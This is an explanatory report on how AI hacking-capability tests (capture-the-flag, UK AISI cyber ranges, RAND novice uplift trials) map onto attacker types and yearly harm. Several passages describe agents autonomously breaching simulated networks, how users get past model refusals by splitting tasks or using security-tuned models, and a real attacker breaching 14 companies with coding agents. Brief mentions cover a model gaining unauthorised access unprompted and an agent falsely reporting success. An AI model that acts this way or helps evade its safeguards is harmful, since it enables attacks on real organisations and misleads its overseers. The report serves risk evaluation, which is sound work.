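# Which tests of AI hacking ability bear on which attackers

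## Three kinds of test and the attackers they stand for

AI developers and government institutes test new models for their ability to attack computer systems. A model that can find a flaw in a web browser helps the browser's maker fix the flaw. It also helps a criminal write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of someone else's machine. Developers use the test results to decide who can access a model and which safeguards it needs before release.

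The tests come in three standard forms. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network of many computers, where an attack may take dozens of steps. In the hardest tests, the model has to find a zero-day (a flaw unknown to those who could fix it) in real, current software. Scores on all three are hard to interpret without knowing how much help a person gave, because real attackers differ in the help they can give. Someone with no training can type a request and wait, while a state hacking unit can have a specialist work with the model for months.

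Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected partners, went through several such tests in quick succession. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model to look overnight for a way to run code on a remote machine and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the model working alone. It solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also has a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10, as The Decoder reported.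 Carlini and colleagues also ran about a thousand searches for flaws in the operating system OpenBSD. Together the searches cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

The overnight exploits bear on whether an untrained person can get a working attack just by asking for one. They are only anecdotes, since Anthropic doesn't say how many requests failed, and engineers at an AI company are not typical amateurs. AISI's range tests whether the model can carry out a long attack without help. The OpenBSD search gives an idea of how much searching a fixed sum of money buys. None of these results shows what an experienced exploit developer could achieve by working with the same model, which is probably what matters most for a state hacking unit.

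### How much the human contributes

The main distinction is whether a human directs the AI's research. OpenAI draws it in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. In most vulnerability research with AI agents, a human researcher asks the agent to build on the researcher's ideas, points it at a part of the software the researcher knows well, and stops it following dead ends. OpenAI wanted to know what Astra could do without this help. Its experts watched the runs for safety and checked the results, but they could not give the model knowledge or ideas or influence the direction of its research.

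Tests like OpenAI's run in autonomous mode, which means that the model gets a goal and tools but no human help with the substance of the task, though people may be present. The model normally also has a scaffold, the code and tools around it that let it act, remember and run helper agents. Astra could use up to 64 of these helpers. A scaffold can also build in human expertise. Anthropic, for example, had Mythos Preview rank a program's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw, and then started the search with the most likely ones. The idea is simple, but it came from a person with some experience. Autonomy in these tests is therefore a matter of degree, and a result from a standard, widely available scaffold is better evidence of what an amateur could do than a result from one that specialists built for the purpose.

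In expert-steered mode, a skilled person directs the model, supplies ideas and stops it from following dead ends. The result reflects what the two can do together, and it is difficult to separate the model's contribution from the person's.

Parallel mode measures how many operations each human operator can run at once, at what cost and with what success rate. Sixty-four agents working on one browser are still a single autonomous attempt. They would be a parallel operation if each attacked a different company. The OpenBSD search is only a partial example. Anthropic published its cost and findings, but the search looked for flaws and did not break into any victim's systems, and the figures leave out the hours staff spent checking the output.

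A human uplift trial differs from all of these because it measures people. Researchers give some participants access to an AI model, withhold it from others and compare their results. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it, so a study needs the second group to measure it. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists such trials among the standard methods and notes that the comparison group may use ordinary resources such as search engines. The measured uplift depends on what that group can use, because a novice with a model may do far better than a novice with no resources and only slightly better than one with a search engine.

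### RAND's five levels of attacker

"Novice" and "state hacker" are loose terms. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, made them more precise in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of how AI companies could protect their models from theft. They defined five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions.

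| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Infrastructure and access | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None in place beforehand | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| OC2 | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access to the target | Individual professional hackers; low-priority attacks by capable groups |
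| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access to the target | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but do have access |
| OC4 | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
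| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each entry describes the upper limit of its level. OC1 covers everything up to the person described, so a novice, meaning an attacker or trial participant without cybersecurity training, is somewhere near the bottom of it. The professional attackers in the AI literature, meaning skilled members of a state hacking unit or an established criminal group, mostly work at OC3 and above. The levels classify operations, so the same gang can run an OC3 operation against a bank while also sending out OC2 attacks. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

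The levels differ in more than team size. RAND's study covered 38 methods that an attacker might use to steal a model, and its experts judged eight of them probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about the theft of AI research know-how and found several methods open to every level, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and tricking employees. These work because the defender has made a mistake. An amateur hardly needs an AI model against a careless target, so succeeding against one with a model's help does not demonstrate much uplift.

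RAND deliberately put skill, money, staff and access on one scale to allow rough comparisons, and acknowledged that this simplifies. The single scale works less well for attackers who use AI, because a model may supply one of these without the others. The Anthropic engineers who woke up to a working exploit had something that would normally take a professional to make. An outsider with the same exploit would still have no attack servers or legal protection, and might not know how to make money from it. It would be misleading to say that the model had moved that person from OC1 to OC3.

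Cost rules out few attackers, at least at the upper levels. The OpenBSD search cost about twice the budget of an OC2 operation, but only around 2% of an OC3 budget. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost Anthropic less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody can know in advance which run will succeed.

### Four factors of yearly harm

The levels describe who attacks but not how often. RAND's feasibility scores refer to a single operation, though RAND notes that many attempts make it more likely that one succeeds. If 100 independent attempts each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are seldom independent (a hundred runs of one model against the same well-defended server may all fail for the same reason), so the true figure could be much lower.

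Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, bring skill and frequency together in one formula, which they apply separately to each type of attack:

yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 groups each attempt a certain kind of attack 10 times a year, that 1% of attempts succeed, and that each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected harm is 200 × 10 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $20 million a year. If a model doubles the success rate, the expected harm rises to $40 million. If it also triples the number of groups able to try, the total is $120 million. Because the factors multiply, modest changes in several can matter as much as a large change in one. In Murray and colleagues' estimates, no single factor dominates.

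An attack is a chain of steps that all have to work, so its chance of success is itself a product of the chances of each step. If three steps have chances of 50%, 5% and 40%, the attack succeeds 1% of the time. Raising the middle step to 50% makes the attack ten times as likely to succeed, while making the first step certain only doubles its chance. A model that scores very well on a step that was already easy adds little to the risk, so test designers look for bottlenecks, the steps where attackers usually fail.

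Human uplift trials with novices bear on how many people could attempt attacks that used to be beyond them, and on how often they would succeed. Autonomous tests bear on the same two factors, but less directly. Expert-steered tests bear mostly on how often professionals would succeed, especially against hardened targets, meaning systems that are patched, well configured and protected by current security measures. Such systems often belong to organizations like banks and power companies, so these tests also bear somewhat on how much harm each successful attack does. Murray and colleagues treat this as a separate effect, "target uplift", the ability to attack larger, more valuable or better defended victims.

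Parallel mode is the natural test of how many attacks each attacker can attempt. Skilled people can work only so many hours, which limits the number of attacks they can carry out (the labour limit). A hacker who works 2,000 hours a year and spends 100 hours on each attack can carry out 20. If AI cuts the hacker's time per attack to one hour, the limit rises to 2,000, even if the hacker is no more skilful.

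Testing a model cannot measure some parts of the formula. The number of attackers depends on motives and the fear of arrest as well as on skill. Harm per success depends on what the victim does and how fast it recovers. A cyber range test in which the model takes over a simulated company doesn't estimate how much a week without computers would harm a real one.

### What a result in one mode implies about another

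Developers rarely test a model in every mode, so people extrapolate. The extrapolation is safer in some directions than in others.

If a model succeeds autonomously, a novice with the same access could probably succeed too. The people running the test supplied only a goal and a set of tools, and a novice can supply a goal. This is roughly what happened when the Anthropic engineers made a request and went to bed while the model did the work.

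However, that inference depends heavily on the novice having the same access as the testers. In its tests of real software, OpenAI gave Astra source code, debugging tools, web access and a high setting for reasoning effort. A member of the public may get a version that refuses such requests, or may be unable to pay for long runs. The inference also covers only the task in the test. If the model wrote an exploit, a novice could probably obtain one, but delivering it to a victim, staying hidden and profiting from the break-in are further steps, each of which could fail. A novice may also stop a run too early or fail to recognise a good result, which is a reason to hold human uplift trials even after a model has passed autonomous tests.

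A model's failure in an autonomous test is weak evidence about how much it would help an expert. The human researcher in OpenAI's description does things, such as choosing where to look and cutting off dead ends, that correct the ways unaided agents tend to fail. A model that spends ten hours on a hopeless idea scores zero in an autonomous test, but it may be very useful to a specialist who notices the problem after ten minutes.

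A failure may also reflect the test more than the model. OpenAI's staff had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened, and it produced working exploits for both. Irregular, an outside security company, evaluated the same model in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, but none in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The targets and test conditions differed, which may explain the different results. Someone who saw only Irregular's result would have had good reason to think that Astra couldn't exploit hardened software, with or without an expert's help.

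However, a model that cannot do easy tasks alone will probably not add much to a specialist's work on hard ones. Failure is weak evidence that a model can't help a specialist mainly when the model completes most of the task.

When an expert steers the model, success does not show that a novice could repeat it. The expert may have supplied the decisive idea, or known which of five plausible leads to drop. Nor does success show that the model helped the expert, unless someone has measured what the expert achieves alone in the same time. A specialist who finds a flaw in two weeks with a model might have found it in three without one. In that case the model saved a week, which is useful to a busy criminal group but is not a new ability. Failure is more informative, because a novice with the same model and budget is unlikely to succeed where capable people tried hard and could not.

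Doing many runs in parallel requires runs that are reliable and need little supervision, and a single autonomous success demonstrates neither. How reliable the runs must be depends on the consequences of a failure. Anthropic could do a thousand runs on OpenBSD because an unsuccessful search did no damage and software could check many of the results. Most of the flaws were memory errors, and an automatic tool can check whether a reported memory error is real. Carlini and colleagues also had another copy of the model screen the reports, and they still sent the most serious ones to human professionals before contacting the software's maintainers.

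Failed attempts matter more in an attack on a live network. A clumsy one can alert the defenders, and someone has to find out which attempts worked. A success rate of 3 in 10, like that of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, would be enough for a patient attacker who needs one victim and can try again. Whether it would be enough for hundreds of simultaneous intrusions depends mostly on how much human attention the failed attempts require. AISI's range measures how far the model gets, which isn't enough to determine that.

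### Two published ways of dividing the risk

An earlier Google DeepMind paper, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), separates *capability uplift*, in which better skills let more people launch sophisticated attacks, from *throughput uplift*, in which attacks grow in scale and speed. It adds a third category for new risks from autonomous systems, such as agents that carry out reconnaissance or deceive people without human direction.

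Rodriguez and colleagues argue that some stages of an attack have always been slow and expensive, which has kept most people out. Finding a zero-day, for instance, can take an expert months. If AI makes these stages cheap, more people can carry out attacks, even if no individual technique is new. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore propose tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of groceries. For each bottleneck, they would measure how long the model takes, how often it succeeds, how much knowledge its user needs and how well it can repeat the task on many targets.

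Throughput uplift corresponds closely to parallel mode, and repetition across targets is a measure of parallel mode. Human uplift trials test for capability uplift. But Rodriguez and colleagues describe capability uplift mainly as widening the pool of attackers, so their scheme has no clear place for a professional who becomes able to break a harder target. The autonomous category also overlaps with the other two, since a fully autonomous agent would raise both the number of people able to attack and the number of attacks each could run.

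Their own test also shows how a result in one mode can be used to support a claim about another. They gave 50 capture-the-flag challenges to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11, including 1 of the 12 hard ones. From this and their wider analysis, they concluded that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale and did not enable breakthroughs. The low score on hard challenges is reasonable evidence against breakthroughs by the model alone. It is weaker evidence about experts using the model, and a count of solved challenges does not measure speed or scale. Their collection of over 12,000 real instances of attempted AI use in cyberattacks is probably more relevant to the claim about speed and scale. The finding describes early 2025, and the models of 2026 score far higher.

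The Frontier Model Forum compared the frameworks that its member companies have each published. These frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model needs more assessment or stronger safeguards. The Forum found that the companies converge on two. The first, *non-expert uplift*, is met when a model significantly helps people with limited cybersecurity skills carry out sophisticated attacks. The second, *autonomous cyberattack*, is met when a model can execute an attack from beginning to end without human intervention. Amazon's threshold is of the first kind, although it concerns help to moderately skilled people, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive security. One of Meta's is of the second kind and concerns the automated takeover of a company network protected according to best practice.

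These thresholds only partly match the testing modes. Human uplift trials address the first threshold and autonomous tests the second, though by the inference above, autonomous success is also evidence about the first. Parallel mode has no separate threshold in this consensus. The Forum includes volume under autonomy because autonomous systems could work continuously on many targets at once. OpenAI's framework is more explicit about volume, since a model reaches its "High" level if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. The thresholds mostly omit highly skilled attackers, although Microsoft's top level mentions a well-resourced expert who uses a model against hardened targets.

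OpenAI also plans for harm that Astra might cause on its own initiative, with no malicious user, for instance by gaining unauthorised access to a system while doing some other task. This case fits neither the consensus on non-experts nor RAND's levels, because there is no human attacker whose skill or budget could be rated. Of the available tests, those in autonomous mode come closest to showing what such a model could do, but they measure its ability when instructed and don't show whether it would act without instruction.

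The Forum leaves open how to weigh uplift that accumulates across many novices against uplift that lets a single actor carry out one very large attack. The four-factor formula does not settle this, because it gives the same yearly harm for a thousand successful attacks that each cause $1 million in damage as for one that causes $1 billion. OpenAI's catastrophe scenarios are all single, very large attacks. They include a self-spreading exploit for widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. For these scenarios, the number of attackers matters less than whether anyone can carry out the attack at all.

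## Novices with chatbots, then agents alone: the RAND studies

Unlike these scenarios, ordinary cybercrime depends heavily on how many people can take part. UK AISI commissioned RAND to study whether AI helps non-experts carry out attacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the human uplift trial that RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants, chosen at random, could use AI models, and the other half worked without them. Random assignment should have made the two halves about equally skilled and motivated, so a large difference in their results would suggest that the AI caused it.

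The participants mostly failed, with or without AI. A few months later RAND gave the same challenges to an AI agent, which solved all of them.

### A trial with 157 people

The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. They included three attack chains, each a series of questions that followed an attack from start to finish. Participants had eight hours. Some were novices, and others were "technical participants", some of whom had a cybersecurity background. RAND wanted to learn about attackers below expert level, so even the stronger participants probably belong around OC1 on its scale.

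The AI models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All are now well behind the best models. Participants used them as chatbots, so they had to ask for help, make sense of the answer and carry out each step themselves.

On the easiest chain, AI access raised the share of participants who finished by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody in either group finished the harder chains. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant, meaning that chance differences between the people with and without AI access could have produced them.

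An 18-point gain sounds large, but a trial of this size can easily fail to confirm one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of the participants were novices, and that 12 of the 40 without AI finished the easiest chain (30%) against 19 of the 40 with it (47.5%). The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary from one trial to the next, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.475 × 0.525 / 40) ≈ 0.107

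or about 11 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly −4 to +39 points. At the bottom of that range the AI did slight harm, and at the top it more than doubled the number of novices who finished. "Not significant" in a trial like this means that the effect is uncertain. It doesn't mean that the effect is small.

The comparison between novices and technical participants is even less certain, because both figures have their own margin of error. If the two tiers were about the same size, the 13-point gap between them would have a margin of error of around 30 points. Aguirre and colleagues therefore call the evidence for greater uplift among novices limited, though they note that it fits the "skill-levelling" found in other studies, where AI helps weaker performers most.

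One comparison comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest on the training platform Hack The Box. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), the 120 teams with AI agents solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the 958 teams without them, but among the top 5% of teams the ratio was only 1.69. The smaller ratio at the top looks like skill-levelling, but teams were not assigned at random, so the AI teams may have been stronger to begin with, and the ratio can easily be large when weaker teams solve very little unaided. Speed followed the opposite pattern. The top AI teams were several times faster than the top human teams, while across all teams that solved anything, those with AI were slightly slower. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same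 contest.

In RAND's trial, AI seemed to speed up novices more than technical participants. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. Neither figure is statistically significant, and both exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish who would otherwise have given up, their slow times would make the AI group look slower, while the comparison group would include only people able to finish without it. The true speed-up for a given novice could therefore be larger than 2.2 times.

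The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that half, or about one in five of everyone with access, needed three or more follow-ups. The lost time matters in an eight-hour test. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with their safeguards on, for people who mostly had little practice at getting around them.

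### Getting started and getting through

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. The AI gave them some mixture of basic skills and motivation, enough to get them started and keep them going. Aguirre and colleagues call this *onboarding* uplift and contrast it with *execution* uplift, a boost to performance on every task in the chain.

The distinction matters more as attacks get longer. In an invented chain of five steps, a novice has a 40% chance of passing the first step and a 70% chance of passing each later one, so the chance of finishing is 0.4 × 0.7⁴, or about 10%. If AI only doubles the chance of passing the first step, the chance of finishing rises to 19%. If it instead makes every step a fifth more likely to succeed, the chance rises to 24%, so the two kinds of help have similar effects. Over twenty steps, the same help with the first step still only doubles the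 chance of finishing, but a gain of a fifth on each step multiplies it by 1.2²⁰, or about 38.

If the chatbots of 2025 mostly gave onboarding uplift, they would have brought more people into short, easy attacks but helped little with long ones. RAND's results on the harder chains are consistent with that. In the four-factor formula, this uplift would mostly increase the number of attackers and attempts, with less effect on the chance that a difficult attack succeeds.

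Results on the later questions are harder to interpret because the people who needed AI to get past the first question were probably weaker, on average, than those who got past it unaided. From the second question on, a simple comparison would set a somewhat weaker group with AI against a somewhat stronger group without it, which could hide a real benefit. The trial is therefore better evidence that onboarding uplift existed than that execution uplift did not.

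The motivational part of onboarding may also work differently outside a study, where a participant stuck on the first question loses nothing by stopping. An attacker who badly wants money or revenge may not need a chatbot's encouragement, though a bored teenager might. RAND still advises companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer because they have AI.

### The same challenges, without the novices

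*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes the retest. RAND used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which lets a model run commands on a computer, read the results and decide what to do next. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both publicly available. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in usage charges. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only to deal with hung processes.

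RAND's trial, published on May 28, 2026, found that novices gained little from AI. RAND's retest superseded that finding four weeks later, on June 25.

| | Trial | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 to January 2026 | Capabilities as of April 2026 |
| AI | Models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Interface | Chatbot | Agent that runs commands itself |
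| Who did the work | 157 novices and technical participants, half of them with AI | The agent, with minimal oversight from RAND |
| Time | Eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved them |

The difference in results is much too large to be luck, but the table shows several possible causes. The models were newer, and they worked as agents instead of passing every command through a person. No new novices took part, so the people at the keyboard had changed too. Separating the first two causes would require at least testing the 2025 models as agents and the 2026 models as chatbots answering novices' questions.

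Other experiments suggest that both changes mattered. Anthropic described an earlier study of ten simulated networks, each with 25 to 50 machines, in which none of the models could complete an attack. When the researchers added a toolkit called Incalmo, the same models could succeed. Better tools alone can therefore turn failure into success, although specialists built parts of Incalmo with those networks in mind, whereas Claude Code is a general product.

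Newer models also do better when the conditions stay the same. UK AISI tested several generations of models on its company network test, which has 32 steps, and let each model use up to 10 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8. It is unknown how much of RAND's result comes from each change.

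The answer would matter for policy. If most of the improvement came from the newer models, a developer could control much of the risk by deciding who gets the next model. But if most of it came from letting the model run commands, older models, including those anyone can download and keep, could become more dangerous whenever someone releases better software for running them as agents.

AISI's network appears to be harder than RAND's challenges. Opus 4.6, which helped to clear all of RAND's challenges, got less than a third of the way through AISI's network on average at that budget. RAND's harder chains were too difficult for nearly all of the participants, but their targets were passive and had flaws to find. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that exercises of this kind are close to saturation, when models solve everything and the scores stop being useful, and that future tests need defenders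 who fight back.

In the retest, RAND saw a model use the progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this mainly as a warning that an agent could exploit what remains of someone else's break-in if the victim has not cleaned up properly. It also means that the second model's time and cost were not those of a fresh attempt. This probably makes little difference, though, because under an hour and under $20 are far below what the human participants needed.

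The retest had no comparison group, but the earlier trial partly makes up for this because it had shown that people with eight hours and no AI almost never finished the harder chains. RAND did not know whether a novice with Claude Code would do as well as Claude Code had done when RAND ran it.

### Whether an agent can stand in for a novice

Sperisen and colleagues write that users without any expertise can now solve all of the challenges in under an hour, provided that they can install Claude Code. This is an inference, since RAND didn't watch any such users try, but there are good reasons for it. A chatbot's user has to understand the advice well enough to act on it and can get stuck at any step, while an agent carries out most of the steps itself.

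People also seem willing to let the AI take over. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes contest teams that planned to work alongside an assistant but often handed it entire tasks under time pressure. If novices do the same, they should perform about as well as the agent does alone. Money can also replace some skill. In AISI's tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no technical sophistication from the operator.

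The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) writes in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that breaking into computers took skill until ready-made tools let people do it without understanding what they were running ("script kiddies"). He says AI is quickly widening this gap between skill and ability. On this view, it is a mistake to ask how much a novice has learned from a model, because an attacker who has learned nothing can still do damage.

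Autonomous tests are also more practical. RAND's trial took months to run and months more to publish, and by then the models it tested were old. A developer that waited for a human trial before choosing safeguards would usually be choosing them for a previous generation of models. An autonomous test takes hours, costs very little and can be repeated on every new model. It can also be repeated often enough to give a precise success rate, which is difficult with a few dozen novices.

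The first counterargument is that people can make an agent's results worse. In the same contest study, experts wrote detailed prompts and did well, while novices wrote poor ones that led to errors and failed tasks. Some novices went "answer shopping", repeating much the same request in the hope of a better reply. But others with little or no experience used the AI to learn and improved. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, and that the model did more work per instruction for users who knew the subject. Those sessions were about programming, but the same could easily be true of hacking.

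A trial in biology gives another reason to be cautious about test scores. Models score well on written biology tests, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices, found that 5.2% of those with a model completed a series of laboratory tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not significant. Still, I doubt this gap between test scores and practical help carries over fully to hacking.

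 A chatbot cannot hold a pipette, whereas an agent can type every command in an attack.

A fairly small experiment could settle much of this. If an agent's success carries over to its users, the effect on RAND's harder chains would be enormous and therefore easy to detect. Suppose 12 novices got Claude Code and 12 got nothing, and eight of the first group finished a hard chain while none of the second did. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 trials. Until someone runs that experiment, the agent's score is probably a better guide than the 2025 trial to the technical part of what a novice can do, because participants in the 2025 trial used a weaker kind of AI than attackers can now get.

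The rest of an attack poses other obstacles, of which setup is the smallest. Sperisen and colleagues accept that installing and running Claude Code may still daunt some people, but a chatbot can talk them through it.

Choosing a target is harder to dismiss. An exercise supplies a target, guarantees that it has a flaw and defines success. A real novice has to find a system that the agent can break into. Suppose, for illustration, that one system in 50 qualifies, and that each attempt costs $5 and takes an hour. On average the novice would need 50 attempts, which would cost $250 and use about two days of computer time, well within RAND's budget for OC1. But 49 of those attempts would be failed attacks on real organisations, any of which might notice.

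A novice would have broken into some of those systems without AI. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied discussions on underground cybercrime forums and found that people with little skill got little use out of AI coding tools, because ready-made scripts worked better for them. Newcomers also valued the company and status that came with learning from other hackers, which a model doesn't provide. These findings are weak evidence about the agents of 2026, which can write a working script for a known flaw when nobody has shared one.

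Safeguards make the comparison harder, because a novice may not get past them. AISI switched them off for its latest trials on a hardened network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that these trials did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. One way around a refusal is to split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, introduces a benchmark of eight simple attacks to test whether models help with such requests. But a novice who doesn't know what the pieces are may struggle to split the job.

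How much protection refusals give also depends on the product. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes a test by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber defences, in which one model refused a task and a related model tuned for security work carried it out. Hackers of all skill levels get past safeguards easily, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Schneier expects safeguards to fail in the long run because people can share open models that have none. It therefore makes sense for a developer deciding whether to release a model to test it first with safeguards off, then measure separately how many novices the safeguards stop.

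Persistence helps attackers more than either RAND study could show. The participants had one eight-hour session, while a real novice can return every evening for months, try a newer model and ask for advice. An agent can also keep trying after repeated failures, so the motivational part of onboarding uplift may matter less. However, a novice may believe an agent that wrongly reports success.

Neither study tested whether an attacker could stay hidden, since the targets were passive. AISI's earlier ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. An agent can get full marks in such a test with methods that would alert a real company's security team. In response to the view that attackers will avoid AI agents because real attacks need stealth and discipline,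 *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that criminals have often adopted cheap automation while it was still unreliable. That seems right for attackers who can tolerate frequent failure, but less so for anyone who needs to get into one particular well-guarded network.

Escaping arrest takes a different kind of knowledge, and using an agent may make it harder because, as the security research group Cisco Talos points out, AI tools leave logs of their users' prompts on the machines where they run. In the case described in Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker had asked the agent to edit a résumé with his full name on it, and the logs contain no confirmation that he made any money. A novice like that may not continue for long, but he had already broken into at least 14 companies by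 the time researchers read the logs.

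## Autonomous attacks on simulated company networks

RAND's agent solved each challenge in under an hour. A company network takes longer to cross, because an intruder who controls one computer usually has to get through several others before reaching anything valuable. UK AISI builds cyber ranges to test whether a model can do this alone. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute had moved beyond capture-the-flag exercises because they were too simple for advanced models and poorly represented the monitoring that a real intruder has to avoid.

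In April 2026, AISI reported that a model had completed a weakly defended range for the first time. By December, two models had completed a hardened one in every run that finished.

### How AISI built the ranges

The Last Ones, the range that Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete, has about 20 computers across four subnets, or sections of a network. Its designers placed weaknesses that form a 32-step path from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI records how many steps the model completes and whether it finishes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model learns whether it has finished but gets no hints about partial progress.

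A second range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Such systems run physical equipment in places like factories and power stations.

The planted weaknesses in both ranges guarantee that the attack is possible. Real networks have no such guarantee, and AISI planted no path in its hardest range, Zero Energy, which it spent five months building with SpecterOps, an American security company. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reported that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, helped to review the design and found no complete route to the goal.

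Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security describes three separate Windows environments, for corporate, management and research systems. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and protective software runs on the machines. The model starts on an attacker's computer that can reach the network, but it has no login details or internet connection. AISI gives it only an objective, which is to gain administrative control of the research systems. The model proves success by recovering the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password.

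### Results from April to December 2026

| Range | Model | Reported | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | April | None |
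| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, while Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. A month later AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished all 32 steps in six of ten runs, compared with three of ten for the first version. Ten runs are too few to measure that improvement well. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons.

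Other evidence suggests the improvement was real. The newer version solved Cooling Tower, while the earlier one got stuck in the office-computer sections and never reached the industrial equipment. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also describes the newer version as much stronger, and notes that some people who thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 were looking at the earlier version's results. A developer can therefore make a model considerably more dangerous without changing its name.

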